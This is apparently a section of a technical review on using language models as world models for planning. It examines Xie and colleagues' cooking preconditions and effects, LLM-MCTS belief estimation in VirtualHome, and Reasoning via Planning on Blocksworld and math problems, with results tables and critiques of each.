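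A later experiment suggests that less orderly training data might be useful. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on plans from two formal planning environments. Every action in the training data was valid, yet the model's internal activity came to distinguish valid from invalid actions. This somewhat weakens the objection to training only on successful actions. The model generally learned the environment better from random sequences of valid actions than from optimal plans, which Emami and colleagues attribute to the random sequences' broader coverage of possible states. The cooking corpus is closer to the optimal plans, since recipes seldom cover the situations that result from a cook's carelessness.

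### How accurate the predictions are

Xie and colleagues recruited people through a crowdsourcing site to judge small samples. They used an automatically generated answer key for the larger test of whether an action was valid.

| What the test measured | Sample | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable preconditions and effects in the corpus | 30 actions | People | 93% |
| Reasonable predicted preconditions | 30 predictions | People | 77% |
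| Reasonable predicted effects | 30 predictions | People | 70% |
| Predicted transitions consistent with common sense | 30 transitions | People | 63% |
| Correct decision on whether an action is valid | 200 cases, half of them valid | Answer key | 81.5% |

The human judgements are imprecise because the samples are small. The 63% for transitions is 19 out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 78%. People judging the same items also agreed only moderately.

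They accepted more of GPT-4's original lists than of the small models' predictions, which suggests that the training did not transfer all of GPT-4's knowledge to the small models. Asking GPT-4 directly for the preconditions and effects might have been more accurate, but each prediction would have cost more.

The effect model probably caused most of the transition errors, since people accepted only 70% of its lists even before GPT-4 did any matching. Wu and Liu provide some support for this. Their method has GPT-4o check preconditions and update the state one action at a time, using action descriptions that people wrote. With this method, GPT-4o answered every question correctly on a Blocksworld benchmark, including questions about whether actions were possible and what state they led to. But prompted updating isn't always reliable. On a state-tracking test in the Visitall domain, GPT-4o scored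 53% with the method and 80% without it.

On the validity test, 81.5% is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. But the answers used for scoring also came from language models. GPT-4 wrote the preconditions and effects, and GPT-4o helped reconstruct the state at each step from them, so the score measures agreement with GPT-4's view of what actions require and change. The starting state also included every precondition that no step in the plan would produce, so any eggs and pans the recipe needed were already there.

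The filtering seems to have helped. Accuracy fell to 74.5% when the team trained the models on a corpus made without the local checks, and to 77.0% without the final filter. The second difference is nine cases out of 200 and could be chance, but scores for word overlap with the answer key also fell.

### Errors over several steps

If each transition has a 63% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting five in a row right is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. Because the 63% figure is uncertain, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 29%. For a plan of 20 steps, the average length in the corpus, the chance of getting every step right is about 1 in 10,000. To get through 20 steps without a mistake half the time, the model would need to be right on about 96.6% of transitions.

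Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this kind of calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never corrects itself. When they tested language models on keeping a running total over many turns, accuracy fell as the task went on. One reason was that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, although recent models that reason before answering did not have this problem. This dependence would make imperfect rollouts worse, but it would not lower the 10% estimate, because a perfect rollout contains no mistakes for the model to see.

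Other kinds of dependence could make perfect rollouts much more common. Suppose the model predicts every step correctly in 63% of recipes and every step wrongly in the rest. Its average accuracy per step is still 63%, and its chance of getting five steps in a row right is also 63%. Accuracy could also fall later in a recipe, as the state grows longer and GPT-4 has more items to compare, which would make perfect rollouts rarer.

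Some mistakes are also harmless. If the model leaves out that the whisk is dirty, this affects the plan only when a later step needs a clean one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of work on agents that carry out long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Xie and colleagues evaluated only single transitions, though other researchers have since measured longer rollouts.

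### Whether a planner could use the predictions

Xie and colleagues analysed whether the model could support "a hypothetical planning system", but did not run a planner. They used 200 actions that were not in the training corpus. For each predicted precondition of these actions, GPT-4o searched the predicted effects of all the corpus actions for a match. The team counted an action as reachable if every precondition had at least one match, which was true of 83.5% of the actions. They multiplied the numbers of matches to count the ways of reaching each action. For example, an action with three preconditions that have five, two and one matches can be reached in 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 ways. The average for reachable actions was 9.7 ways.

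Matching every precondition to an action that satisfies it does not guarantee a plan. Suppose a recipe needs melted butter in a cold pan. Heating the pan melts the butter and chilling the pan makes it cold, so both preconditions have a match, but each action can undo the other's result.

The cooking analysis resembles a simplification that planning researchers use deliberately. *The FF Planning System* (2011) describes a planner that estimates how to reach a goal by ignoring all delete lists, as if nothing ever stopped being true. Any real plan also solves this *relaxed* problem, as *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) states, but a solution to the relaxed problem may fail in the real one. The cooking analysis simplifies further, because it doesn't check whether the actions that supply the matching effects are possible.

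It can also miss possible actions, because a precondition such as having salt may be true from the start without any action producing it. The 83.5% figure therefore measures how well the predicted preconditions and effects link up, which the corpus procedure specifically encouraged. It is weak evidence of how many actions a cook could reach.

Reachability is still hard for newer models that predict single steps fairly well. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on formal planning problems. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 76.2% of questions about the next state but only 6.9% of questions about action reachability. Larger models and longer reasoning improved single-step predictions but made little difference to reachability.

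Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of valid and invalid actions from five planning domains. From the trained networks they extracted STRIPS descriptions of the actions' preconditions and effects, which ordinary planning programs could use to solve problems with new starting states and goals.

*CausGround* (2026) applies the idea to household tasks. The system tries actions under different conditions and records which conditions separate success from failure and what consistently changes after a success. It then gives the relevant preconditions and effects to a language model that plans from images. On a version of VirtualHome, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 10.7% to 44.0% without fine-tuning. On the longest tasks, the rate rose from 0% to 20%. Xie and colleagues took their preconditions and effects from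 GPT-4's account of cooking, not from trying actions in an environment, so this result doesn't show that their lists would help a planner as much.

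## Prompting for a guess about the hidden state: LLM-MCTS

Xie and colleagues' cooking system treats any fact missing from the state as false, so eggs in an unopened fridge count as absent. A robot in an unfamiliar home can't plan that way, because most of what it needs is out of sight. LLM-MCTS, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, prompts GPT-3.5 to guess where things are and suggest what to do next, and uses both answers in a Monte Carlo tree search.

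The tasks take place in VirtualHome. A typical instruction is to put one plate in the kitchen cabinet and one chicken in the microwave. The paper's supplement lists four rooms, about 20 containers and surfaces, and more than 80 kinds of movable object. The robot can walk, open, close, grab and put things down. At each step it receives a list of only the visible objects and how they relate to one another, such as an apple on the kitchen counter. Planning researchers call this kind of problem a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP).

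### Turning answers into a belief

The prompt names the rooms, containers and surfaces, gives three worked examples, and asks for the possible positions of one object. For an apple, the reply might be "inside fridge, on kitchen table". Zhao and colleagues ask the same question several times, count how often each place comes up, and divide by the total. A place that never comes up gets a probability of 0.001 instead of zero, so that a bad guess cannot rule out the right answer. They use the same procedure to guess which rooms the containers and surfaces are in.

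Suppose an apple could be in any of 20 places in a home, and GPT-3.5 gives ten answers about where it is, each naming one place. The robot opens the fridge and finds no apple, and later doesn't find it in the kitchen cabinet or on the coffee table either.

| Place | Answers | Starting belief | Fridge empty | Cabinet and coffee table also empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 5 | 0.492 | 0 | 0 |
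| Kitchen cabinet | 3 | 0.295 | 0.580 | 0 |
| Coffee table | 2 | 0.197 | 0.387 | 0 |
| Each of the 17 other places | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.059 |

The starting numbers are slightly below 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 because the 17 other places get a small share of the probability. Each failed search sets one entry to zero and rescales the others. If the robot sees the apple, the apple's place gets 1 and every other place gets 0.

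Without the 0.001 minimum, the last column would contain only zeros and the robot would have nowhere left to look. The minimum keeps the search going, but the oven is now as likely as the kitchen counter in the robot's belief. The update uses only what the robot has seen and doesn't query the language model again.

The starting belief also measures how often GPT-3.5 names a place, which may differ from how often people keep apples there. With ten answers, a place the model would name 5% of the time has a 60% chance of never coming up. The worked examples could influence the answers too. One puts strawberries in the fridge or on the kitchen table, which nearly gives away the answer for apples.

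### How suggested actions steer the search

Each round of the search takes place in an imagined home, with a position for every object drawn from the belief. Because the robot doesn't know the true state, each node of the tree stands for a history h, the actions and observations so far. At each node the search picks the action with the largest value of

Q(h,a) + c·π̂(a|h)·√N(h) / (N(h,a) + 1)

This is the variant of the UCT formula that includes a prior, applied to histories instead of states. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. The language model provides π̂(a|h), an estimate of the probability that a sensible agent would choose action a given history h.

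To obtain π̂, the program gives GPT-3.5 the goal, the actions completed so far and the current observation, and asks for the next steps. It repeats the request several times, and actions that come up often get a high π̂. GPT-3.5 writes free text, so the program replaces each suggestion with the valid action closest in meaning. It measures closeness by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a phrase's meaning.

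The sample command in *llm-mcts* (2023), the code that Zhao, Lee and Hsu released, sets c to 24. Suppose the search has visited a node 25 times. Walking to the kitchen has a π̂ of 0.5 and nine visits, so its second term is 24 × 0.5 × 5 / 10 = 6. Walking to the bathroom has a π̂ of 0.1 and one visit, so its second term is 24 × 0.1 × 5 / 2, also 6. The kitchen's π̂ is five times as high, but the terms are equal because the search has tried the bathroom only once. With nine visits, the bathroom's second term would be 1.2.

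The search estimates a new node's value by taking random actions from it. The sample command allows 100 simulations of up to 20 steps and discounts rewards by 5% per step, so a success 20 steps away counts for about 36% of an immediate one.

### Where the transitions come from

In the first illustration in the conference slides, a planner passes the language model the robot's action, going to the kitchen, and the model returns an observation, the next state and a reward. A model that did all this would be a complete world model, but the implementation uses the language model for much less.

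Zhao and colleagues treat the transitions as deterministic and known. The planner computes them from VirtualHome's rules, which also determine which actions are valid. To grab an object, for example, the robot must be close to it and have nothing in its hands, and afterwards it is holding the object. A program can check whether the robot has met its goal, such as having two apples inside the fridge. Before the planner starts, a script in the released code generates the "world model" by asking GPT-3.5 about positions.

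GPT-3.5 does only the first of a world model's four jobs, guessing the hidden starting state. Ma, Song and colleagues (2024) describe the method the same way in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied AI*.

There is some basis for calling the guess a world model, because the positions of objects affect what an action will reveal. The rules predict that opening the fridge leaves it open, but not what the robot will see inside. With the starting belief above, the planner expects to find the apple there with probability 0.49, a number that comes from GPT-3.5. But the language model never has to predict that the fridge must be open before the robot can reach in. A table of where people usually keep things could replace the language model here, but someone would have to write it for 80 kinds of object.

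This limits how far the method can be adapted by changing the prompt. For a new apartment, someone can edit the prompt's list of rooms and furniture. But if the fridge gets a child lock, the planner's rules will be wrong, and changing the question about apples won't correct them.

### Results in VirtualHome

Zhao and colleagues tested the robot on moving one, two or three objects. Tasks were either familiar, meaning the training data contained the same combination of object and destination, or novel. The tests took place both in apartments from the training data and in new ones.

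LLM-MCTS was compared with systems that lacked one of its parts. One used GPT-3.5 as a policy without search. Another searched with GPT-3.5's belief but did not use its suggested actions. The comparison also included a GPT-2 policy fine-tuned on demonstrations from a hand-built expert that could see the whole apartment while planning.

LLM-MCTS beat the search alone and both policies. The margin was wide on complex, novel tasks, according to the paper's abstract. According to the slides, a more accurate world model improved the policy's accuracy, and the policy made planning more efficient.

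The search needs GPT-3.5's suggestions to find good action sequences. One of the successful runs in the supplement took 12 actions to put away a plate and a chicken. With 30 valid actions at every step, there would be about 5 × 10¹⁷ sequences of that length, and 100 simulations would almost never find a good one by chance. The suggestions direct the search to sequences that people would consider sensible. A high success rate is therefore evidence that the combination works, but only indirect evidence that the guesses about positions are accurate.

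The tests also favor the language model's guesses about where objects are, because the simulator places objects according to a predefined common-sense distribution in both the old and new apartments. Objects in unusual places, such as apples in a bathroom cabinet, would be a harder test. "Novel" also means something different for each policy, since GPT-2 was trained on the familiar combinations while GPT-3.5 was given at most a few examples in its prompt.

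Most of the failures came from the policy. In one run, GPT-3.5 suggested walking to a fork that wasn't in view. The program replaced this with the nearest valid action, walking to a knife, which the robot did repeatedly. In other runs, the robot kept opening and closing the microwave. Wrong beliefs also caused some failures. When GPT-3.5 guessed that an apple was on the coffee table or the nightstand, the robot went through the living room and bedroom before it tried the kitchen. Zhao and colleagues partly blame the random actions used to estimate values, which can make a wrong guess about the apple look better than a right one.

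GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and because it was a weak policy, the search may have looked more valuable than it would today. *Scalable Task Planning via Large Language Models and Structured World Representations* (2024) compared planners on problems from which a language model had already removed irrelevant objects. GPT-4o, choosing one action at a time without a search, succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest problems. It beat GPT-3.5, which often chose actions that brought it no closer to the goal, and plain MCTS, which became less practical as the problems grew.

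### Later tests of the same division of labour

The idea of taking a starting belief from a language model and leaving the rest to a planner has held up better than LLM-MCTS's scores. In *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026) measured how useful such a belief is. Their system, CoCo-TAMP, gives GPT-4o a multiple-choice question about where an object is and reads off the probability of each answer's letter. One query yields the whole distribution, so no place can be left out by chance during sampling.

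CoCo-TAMP also accounts for partial views, whereas LLM-MCTS assigns a probability of zero to any place where the robot has looked without success. Suppose the robot sees only half of a shelf and believes the apple is on that shelf with a probability of 0.5. With CoCo-TAMP's error rates of 1%, failing to see the apple lowers this probability only to about 0.34, because the apple could be in the hidden half.

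In simulated homes with six rooms and 12 surfaces, a planner that started with no information about where objects were took 1,205 seconds longer on average than the full system. When it started with GPT-4o's belief about their locations, the difference fell to 248 seconds. The starting belief removed a smaller share of the difference in homes with more surfaces per room. With eight rooms and 32 surfaces, the planner without the starting belief took 3,018 seconds longer than the fastest version of the system, and adding the belief reduced the difference to 1,925 seconds. Both figures are uncertain by more than 1,000 seconds.

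The full system also uses the tendency of similar objects to be in the same place. If the robot sees a banana on a table, the system raises the probability that the apple is there. In a small mock apartment, a real robot took 365 seconds with neither the similarity rule nor the starting belief, 112 seconds with the rule alone and 100 seconds with both. The starting belief added little to the rule in a home with only three surfaces.

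Kim and colleagues also put objects in random places, where common sense misleads. The planners that updated their beliefs with Bayes' rule always finished the task. When GPT-4o instead updated the beliefs from a description of what the robot had just seen, the planner exceeded its limit of 100 new plans in three of five trials. That supports Zhao and colleagues' choice to get the starting belief from the language model and then update it directly from observations.

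Other recent planners extend the starting belief or repair it. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) has a language model propose what an ambiguous instruction refers to and where hidden objects are. It can add new proposals after an observation rules out old ones, which addresses the problem in the last column of the apple table. *Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments* (2026) adds a memory of the household's habits, such as a user always leaving a coffee cup on the study table. In *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026), the planner removes each container from its list after searching it, so a poor guess slows the search but never makes the planner miss an object that is there.

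### When asking for a model beats asking for a policy

Zhao and colleagues also propose a general rule for choosing whether to use a language model as a world model or as a policy. They base it on *minimum description length*, the principle that among explanations that fit the data, the shortest is likely to do best on new cases. They argue that if a task's world model has a much shorter description than its policy, asking a language model for the world model and planning with that will probably work better than asking for the policy.

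The paper's simplest example is multiplication. To answer 14128 × 8634 directly, a policy stored as a table would need an entry for every pair of a five-digit and a four-digit number, or 810 million entries. The alternative takes single-digit products from the language model and combines them using the method taught in school. It needs a table of 100 entries and a procedure whose length doesn't depend on the size of the numbers.

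The travel example is closer to planning. A policy is a table that gives the next stop for every pair of current city and destination. For a traveller in Singapore heading for New Orleans, the next stop should be San Francisco. The world model is a map of direct flights, and a search program finds routes on it. Suppose each of 500 cities has direct flights to ten others, and naming a city takes 9 bits. The policy table then takes about 2.2 million bits for its 500 × 499 entries, while the map takes 45,000 bits for its 5,000 flights. According to the slides, using the language model for the map worked better in the experiments than using it for the policy.

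Behind the rule is a theorem from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*. For a predictor with a description of L bits, learned from m independent examples, it guarantees with probability 1 − δ that

true error ≤ training error + √((L + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.15 for the flight map and 1.06 for the policy table. The map's error rate on new cases is therefore at most 15 percentage points above its training error rate. The theorem guarantees nothing for the table, since no error rate can exceed 1.

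The theorem only sets upper limits on error, so a predictor with a loose limit may still be accurate. It also assumes that the training examples resemble the test cases and that the length of the description is known. But a language model learns from many kinds of text, and nobody knows how compactly its weights encode flight routes. In *Fast and Accurate Task Planning using Neuro-Symbolic Language Models*, Kwon, Kim and Kim (2024) wanted to use description length to choose between two planners, but found it "quite hard" to derive for a difficult task. They suggest measuring planning time on sample problems instead.

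The two error rates also measure different things. The map's error rate counts wrong flights, whereas a traveller cares about wrong routes. Errors compound along a route, as they do in any rollout, and a search for the shortest route will favour nonexistent flights that shorten it.

A more basic objection is that the flight map and the search program together are already a description of the policy, because they determine the next stop for every pair of cities. This description is hardly longer than the map. The shortest description of a policy can never be much longer than that of a world model plus a planner. The comparison with a table works only if the policy has to answer without searching.

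Under that restriction, the argument has mathematical support. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) studied circuits with a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation they can do before producing an output. They proved that in a broad class of environments, a circuit of modest size can compute the transitions and rewards, but a circuit that computes the long-run value of each action must be exponentially large. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs environments with equally simple transitions in which finding the best action is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It adds that the gap could be wider when the agent sees only part of the state. These results show what can happen in some environments, which may not include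 tasks like moving apples around a kitchen.

Language models can now work through a problem before answering. A model that writes out long multiplication before it gives the answer is following the short procedure, even if its user asked only for the product. *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, a follow-up by Kang, Zhao and colleagues from the same group, found that such step-by-step reasoning helps largely because it breaks a hard task into steps that are easier to learn. A policy that reasons this way can do some of the planner's work itself, which reduces the advantage of asking for a world model.

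The rule also makes LLM-MCTS's own world model look shorter than a full one would be. To describe a home with 100 objects and 20 containers and surfaces, GPT-3.5 has to supply only 120 positions, because VirtualHome's rules already contain the preconditions and effects of opening, grabbing and putting things down. Without a simulator to provide those rules, the language model would have to predict them too, making the description of its world model longer.

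## Prompting for the next state: Reasoning via Planning

In Reasoning via Planning (RAP), the language model predicts the transitions, whereas LLM-MCTS leaves them to VirtualHome's rules. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) use two prompts with the same frozen model. With one, the model proposes an action for the current state, and with the other, it predicts the next state. A Monte Carlo tree search combines the two and runs entirely on predicted states, without an environment.

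The main comparison is with *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a model writes out its steps before the final answer. For a Blocksworld puzzle, those steps are only a list of moves. With RAP, the model also writes down the state after each move, so it can return to an earlier state and try a different move. It can also propose the next move from the current state alone.

### States and actions in three kinds of problem

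Hao and colleagues applied RAP to Blocksworld, the school math problems in GSM8K, and PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules.

| Task | State | Action | Predicted next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Where each block is and what the hand holds | Pick up, put down, stack or unstack a block | The new arrangement |
| GSM8K | The values worked out so far | Ask a subquestion | The same values plus the answer |
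| PrOntoQA | The one fact under consideration | Choose a rule | The fact that the rule yields |

In a math problem, the task might be to find how many rolls a baker has left after making 4 trays of 12 and selling 30. The first action might be to ask how many rolls the baker made. The model answers 48, and that answer becomes part of the state. In a logic puzzle, the state might be "Sally is an insect" and the action might be the rule that each insect is six-legged, so the next state is "Sally is six-legged".

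In Blocksworld, a program lists the valid moves. A math problem has too many possible subquestions to list, so the search samples a fixed number of them from the model.

### How RAP scores a step

RAP has four kinds of reward, and each task uses one or two of them.

The *likelihood* reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an action, so more probable actions score higher. The Blocksworld reward combines this with a *task-specific* reward, which rises with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets. A very large bonus for meeting all of them ensures that the search picks a plan that reaches the goal.

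Mathematics problems use two rewards. The first is *agreement*. The model answers the same subquestion several times, and the reward is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven of ten samples put the baker's output at 48 rolls, the reward is 0.7. A model that makes the same mistake every time would still score 1. The second is *self-evaluation*. The model assesses its own step, and the reward is the probability it gives to "Yes". In GSM8K, it assesses whether the subquestion is helpful. PrOntoQA uses only self-evaluation.

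The two mathematics rewards combine as

r = r₁^α · r₂^(1−α)

where r₁ is self-evaluation, r₂ is agreement and α sets their relative weight. With α = 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.7 give about 0.79. Adding such scores along a path would favour long chains of pointless questions, because every step adds something positive. RAP therefore values a step by the best average reward on any path that continues from it.

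### A two-move problem with one wrong prediction

Suppose a puzzle starts with a red block and a blue block side by side on the table. Both are clear, meaning nothing is on top of them, and the hand is empty. The goal is to get the red block onto the blue one. The search explores two plans, and the model makes one mistake, swapping the blocks in the last row.

| Plan | Action | Predicted next state | True next state |
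|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pick up red | Hand holds red; blue is on the table and clear | The same |
| A | Stack red on blue | Red is on blue; blue is on the table; red is clear; hand is empty | The same |
| B | Pick up blue | Hand holds blue; red is on the table and clear | The same |
| B | Stack blue on red | Red is on blue; blue is on the table; red is clear; hand is empty | Blue is on red; red is on the table; blue is clear; hand is empty |

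Both plans now appear to reach the goal, so both get the same bonus, say 100 points, and differ only in their likelihood reward. Suppose the model gives picking up blue a probability of 0.6, picking up red 0.4, and each stacking move 0.9. Plan A scores 100 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.9, or about 98.98. Plan B scores 100 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.9, or about 99.38. Hao and colleagues usually got the best results by choosing the path with the highest total reward. That rule selects plan B here, but plan B fails in the real puzzle.

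More searching would not help, because the tree stores the wrong state and reuses it on every visit. An error can also hide a correct plan. For example, if the model wrongly reported that the blue block was no longer clear after the hand picked up the red one, the program would not list stacking red on blue as a valid move.

### Results in Blocksworld

The main experiment used LLaMA-33B on 201 puzzles, of which 30 need two moves, 57 need four and 114 need six. None has more than five blocks. Every prompt contained four solved examples.

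| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain-of-thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, chain-of-thought, best of 10 plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP, 10 search iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP, 20 search iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

RAP with 20 iterations solved 64% of all the puzzles, while the same model with chain-of-thought solved about 3%. Extra attempts do not explain the difference, since ten tries per puzzle barely helped chain-of-thought. Doubling the iterations also raised RAP's success rate on the harder six-move puzzles from 26% to 42%. Longer searches would have helped less if wrong predictions like the one in plan B were common.

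The paper's claim of a 33% relative gain over GPT-4 is based on GPT-4's weighted average of 48%. Nearly all of that gain is on the shorter puzzles. On the six-move puzzles, RAP solved about 48 and GPT-4 about 46. The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-4 wrote one complete plan without a search or a list of valid moves.

Hao and colleagues then ran the full benchmark of 602 puzzles with Llama-2 70B and ten iterations. When the worked examples came from puzzles of the same length, RAP solved 65% and chain-of-thought 8%. When they came from puzzles of any length, which is closer to real use, RAP solved 51% and chain-of-thought 5%. In this harder setting, RAP's success rate fell from 74% on six-move puzzles to 9% on twelve-move ones.

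For these runs the team shortened the worked examples in the prompts as the search went deeper. A puzzle with two moves left resembles a two-move puzzle, and the model did better when the examples were similarly short. This adjustment is only possible because RAP has a written state from which to restart the problem.

### Results in mathematics and logic

The baselines for mathematics included *least-to-most* prompting, which splits a problem into subquestions before answering any of them. Both baselines were also run with voting, where the model solves the problem several times and the most common answer is used. RAP's equivalent combines the answers from different search iterations.

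| Method | GSM8K answers | PrOntoQA answers | PrOntoQA proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4% | 87.8% | 64.8% |
| Chain-of-thought with voting | 46.8% | 89.8% | – |
| Least-to-most | 25.5% | – | – |
| Least-to-most with voting | 42.5% | – | – |
| RAP, one iteration | 40.0% | – | – |
| RAP | 48.6% | 94.2% | 78.8% |
| RAP with combined answers | 51.6% | – | – |

RAP ran ten iterations on GSM8K and 20 on PrOntoQA, and the voting baselines used the same numbers of samples. The gains are much smaller than in Blocksworld. On GSM8K, RAP scores 19 points higher than a single chain of thought, but voting alone achieves most of that gain. When RAP and chain of thought both pool ten answers, RAP leads by about five points. On PrOntoQA, the gain is clearest for proofs, which are a stricter test than true-or-false answers because a model can get half of those right by guessing.

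### What the rewards contribute

Hao and colleagues reran Blocksworld with different combinations of rewards.

| Rewards | Success |
|---|---|
| Likelihood, goal comparison and self-evaluation | 91% |
| Likelihood and goal comparison (the main setting) | 88% |
| Likelihood only | 46% |
| Goal comparison only | 21% |
| Self-evaluation only | 14% |
| None | 2% |

On four-move puzzles, a search without rewards did no better than chain-of-thought, so predicting states is not enough. The likelihood reward, which reflects the model's skill as a policy, is the most useful single reward. Adding the goal comparison nearly doubles the success rate. The goal comparison depends on the predicted states, so its benefit is the best evidence in the paper that the predictions are fairly accurate. If they were often wrong, the comparison would steer the search toward false successes.

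The pattern is different in mathematics. On 300 GSM8K problems, adding self-evaluation to agreement raised accuracy from 35.0% to 41.0% with one iteration, but only from 44.7% to 45.0% with ten. Adding likelihood instead lowered the ten-iteration score to 42.3%. Hao and colleagues suggest that likelihood works in Blocksworld because every move follows a fixed pattern of words. A subquestion can be phrased in many ways, so its probability depends partly on unimportant wording. Self-evaluation is weaker in Blocksworld than in mathematics because a model can often spot an arithmetic slip, but judging a block move requires thinking several moves ahead.

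### How much of the Blocksworld model comes from outside

RAP's language model does more of a world model's work than GPT-3.5 does in LLM-MCTS, but in Blocksworld much of that work is still done for it. The benchmark's rules determine which moves are valid, so the model never has to work out an action's preconditions. One of the two rewards comes from comparing the state with the goal. The starting state is fully visible, so the model doesn't have to guess any of it. As a world model, it only has to predict the effect of each valid move.

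The model does not have to rely on general knowledge even for the effects of a move. The prompt states the rules in English, including that the hand becomes empty after it puts down or stacks a block. It also gives worked examples of the same kind of move, each with the state before, the change and the state after. The model applies these written rules to a new arrangement, which is useful but provides little evidence of whether it knows how blocks behave.

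To isolate the value of the predictions, someone could replace them with an exact simulator and see how much the success rate rises. Hao and colleagues did not report that test, or how often the predicted states were right. A later paper, *LLM Reasoners* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), gives better evidence of their value. It compares RAP with Tree of Thoughts, which searches over reasoning steps but keeps only a list of past steps as its state. With Llama-2 70B, RAP solved 51% of Blocksworld puzzles and Tree of Thoughts at most 9%. *LLM Reasoners* attributes the difference to RAP's explicit world model, but RAP could also use additional rewards on some tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the predictions.

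The opposite approach is to stop using the language model to predict the next state. *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning* (2024) describes a related search method in which rules compute the next Blocksworld state and the language model only chooses moves. In *Thought of Search* (2024), Katz, Kokel and colleagues went further. They had GPT-4 write code that generates every valid next state, and a person checked the code. An ordinary exhaustive search using that code solved all 502 Blocksworld puzzles in their test, and the same approach answered all 4,000 of their PrOntoQA questions with valid proofs.

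Katz and colleagues call RAP *unsound*, meaning that it can return a plan that does not work, such as Plan B above. They add that any mechanism able to catch all such mistakes could probably generate the next states itself, making the language model's predictions unnecessary. This argument is strong when applied to Blocksworld and PrOntoQA, whose rules are easy to write down. Hao and colleagues had defended RAP as more general than code-based planners because it also handles open-ended mathematics and logic. After Katz and colleagues' results, that defence rests mostly on mathematics, the task where it is least clear that RAP is modelling a world.

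### Whether an answered question is a state of the world

The formula p(s'|s,a) doesn't require s to describe anything physical. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, distinguishes concrete domains, such as chess or a robot's surroundings, from abstract ones, such as reasoning, where researchers have to decide what counts as a state. By this account, RAP's approach to math problems fits the formula, since the state is the problem plus its answered subquestions and the language model predicts the next state. Hu and Shu defend treating reasoning this way by analogy with people, who also try out possible derivation steps and check how close each intermediate conclusion brings them to a solution.

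This view has some merit. The baker's output is 48 rolls whatever the model answers, so a predicted "state" can be right or wrong, just as a predicted arrangement of blocks can. Looking ahead is useful in both cases because a poor early choice may not become apparent until several steps later.

Asking how many rolls the baker made does not change the number of rolls, which is 48 both before and after the question. The sale of 30 rolls does change it, but the sale isn't one of RAP's actions. A subquestion is more like looking inside a fridge than taking an apple out, except that the model observes nothing and gets the answer from its own reasoning. Applying a rule in the logic puzzles doesn't change the facts either, because Sally has six legs whether or not anyone applies the rule.

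Asking a subquestion has no preconditions in the world and can't break anything, so RAP's results in mathematics provide no evidence that a model can predict failed or irreversible actions. Predicting those is much of the reason for wanting a world model. There is also no environment to correct a false answer. *LLM Reasoners* reports an example from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about everyday knowledge. RAP's final answers were right 77% of the time, but only 28% of its chains of reasoning passed an automatic check for errors, compared with 34% for chain-of-thought. Repeated subquestions encouraged the model to add unnecessary details, some of them false.

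Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, report that "world model" is used narrowly for a learned transition function with a reward predictor, and broadly for a general simulator that supports reasoning about causes and alternatives. RAP's approach to math problems fits the form of the narrow definition. Chu and colleagues require a world model to answer questions about interventions, and the approach doesn't meet that standard because a subquestion doesn't intervene in anything. It is more accurate to call this approach a search over inferences and to reserve "world model" for what RAP does in Blocksworld.

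### What later work kept

Surveys still cite RAP for using one language model both to propose actions and to simulate the states and rewards that follow, as *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes it. Research on reasoning, however, has largely stopped using a predicted state. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) adopts RAP's two roles but defines the state as the problem plus the reasoning so far. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *Attention as a Compass* (2025), which concern models trained to reason, define the next state as the current text with the new step appended. Appending the step always gives exactly the right next state, so no prediction is needed, and *LLM Reasoners* had earlier called this kind of world model trivial.

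RAP runs only one simulation to estimate the value of a new state, and *MASTER* (2025) questions whether a single run can approximate the true reward. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) ran RAP on Blocksworld with Claude models but had to replace the likelihood reward, which had mattered most in the original ablation, because the commercial interface does not reveal word probabilities. These runs covered only ten puzzles, too few to show how well RAP works with stronger models.

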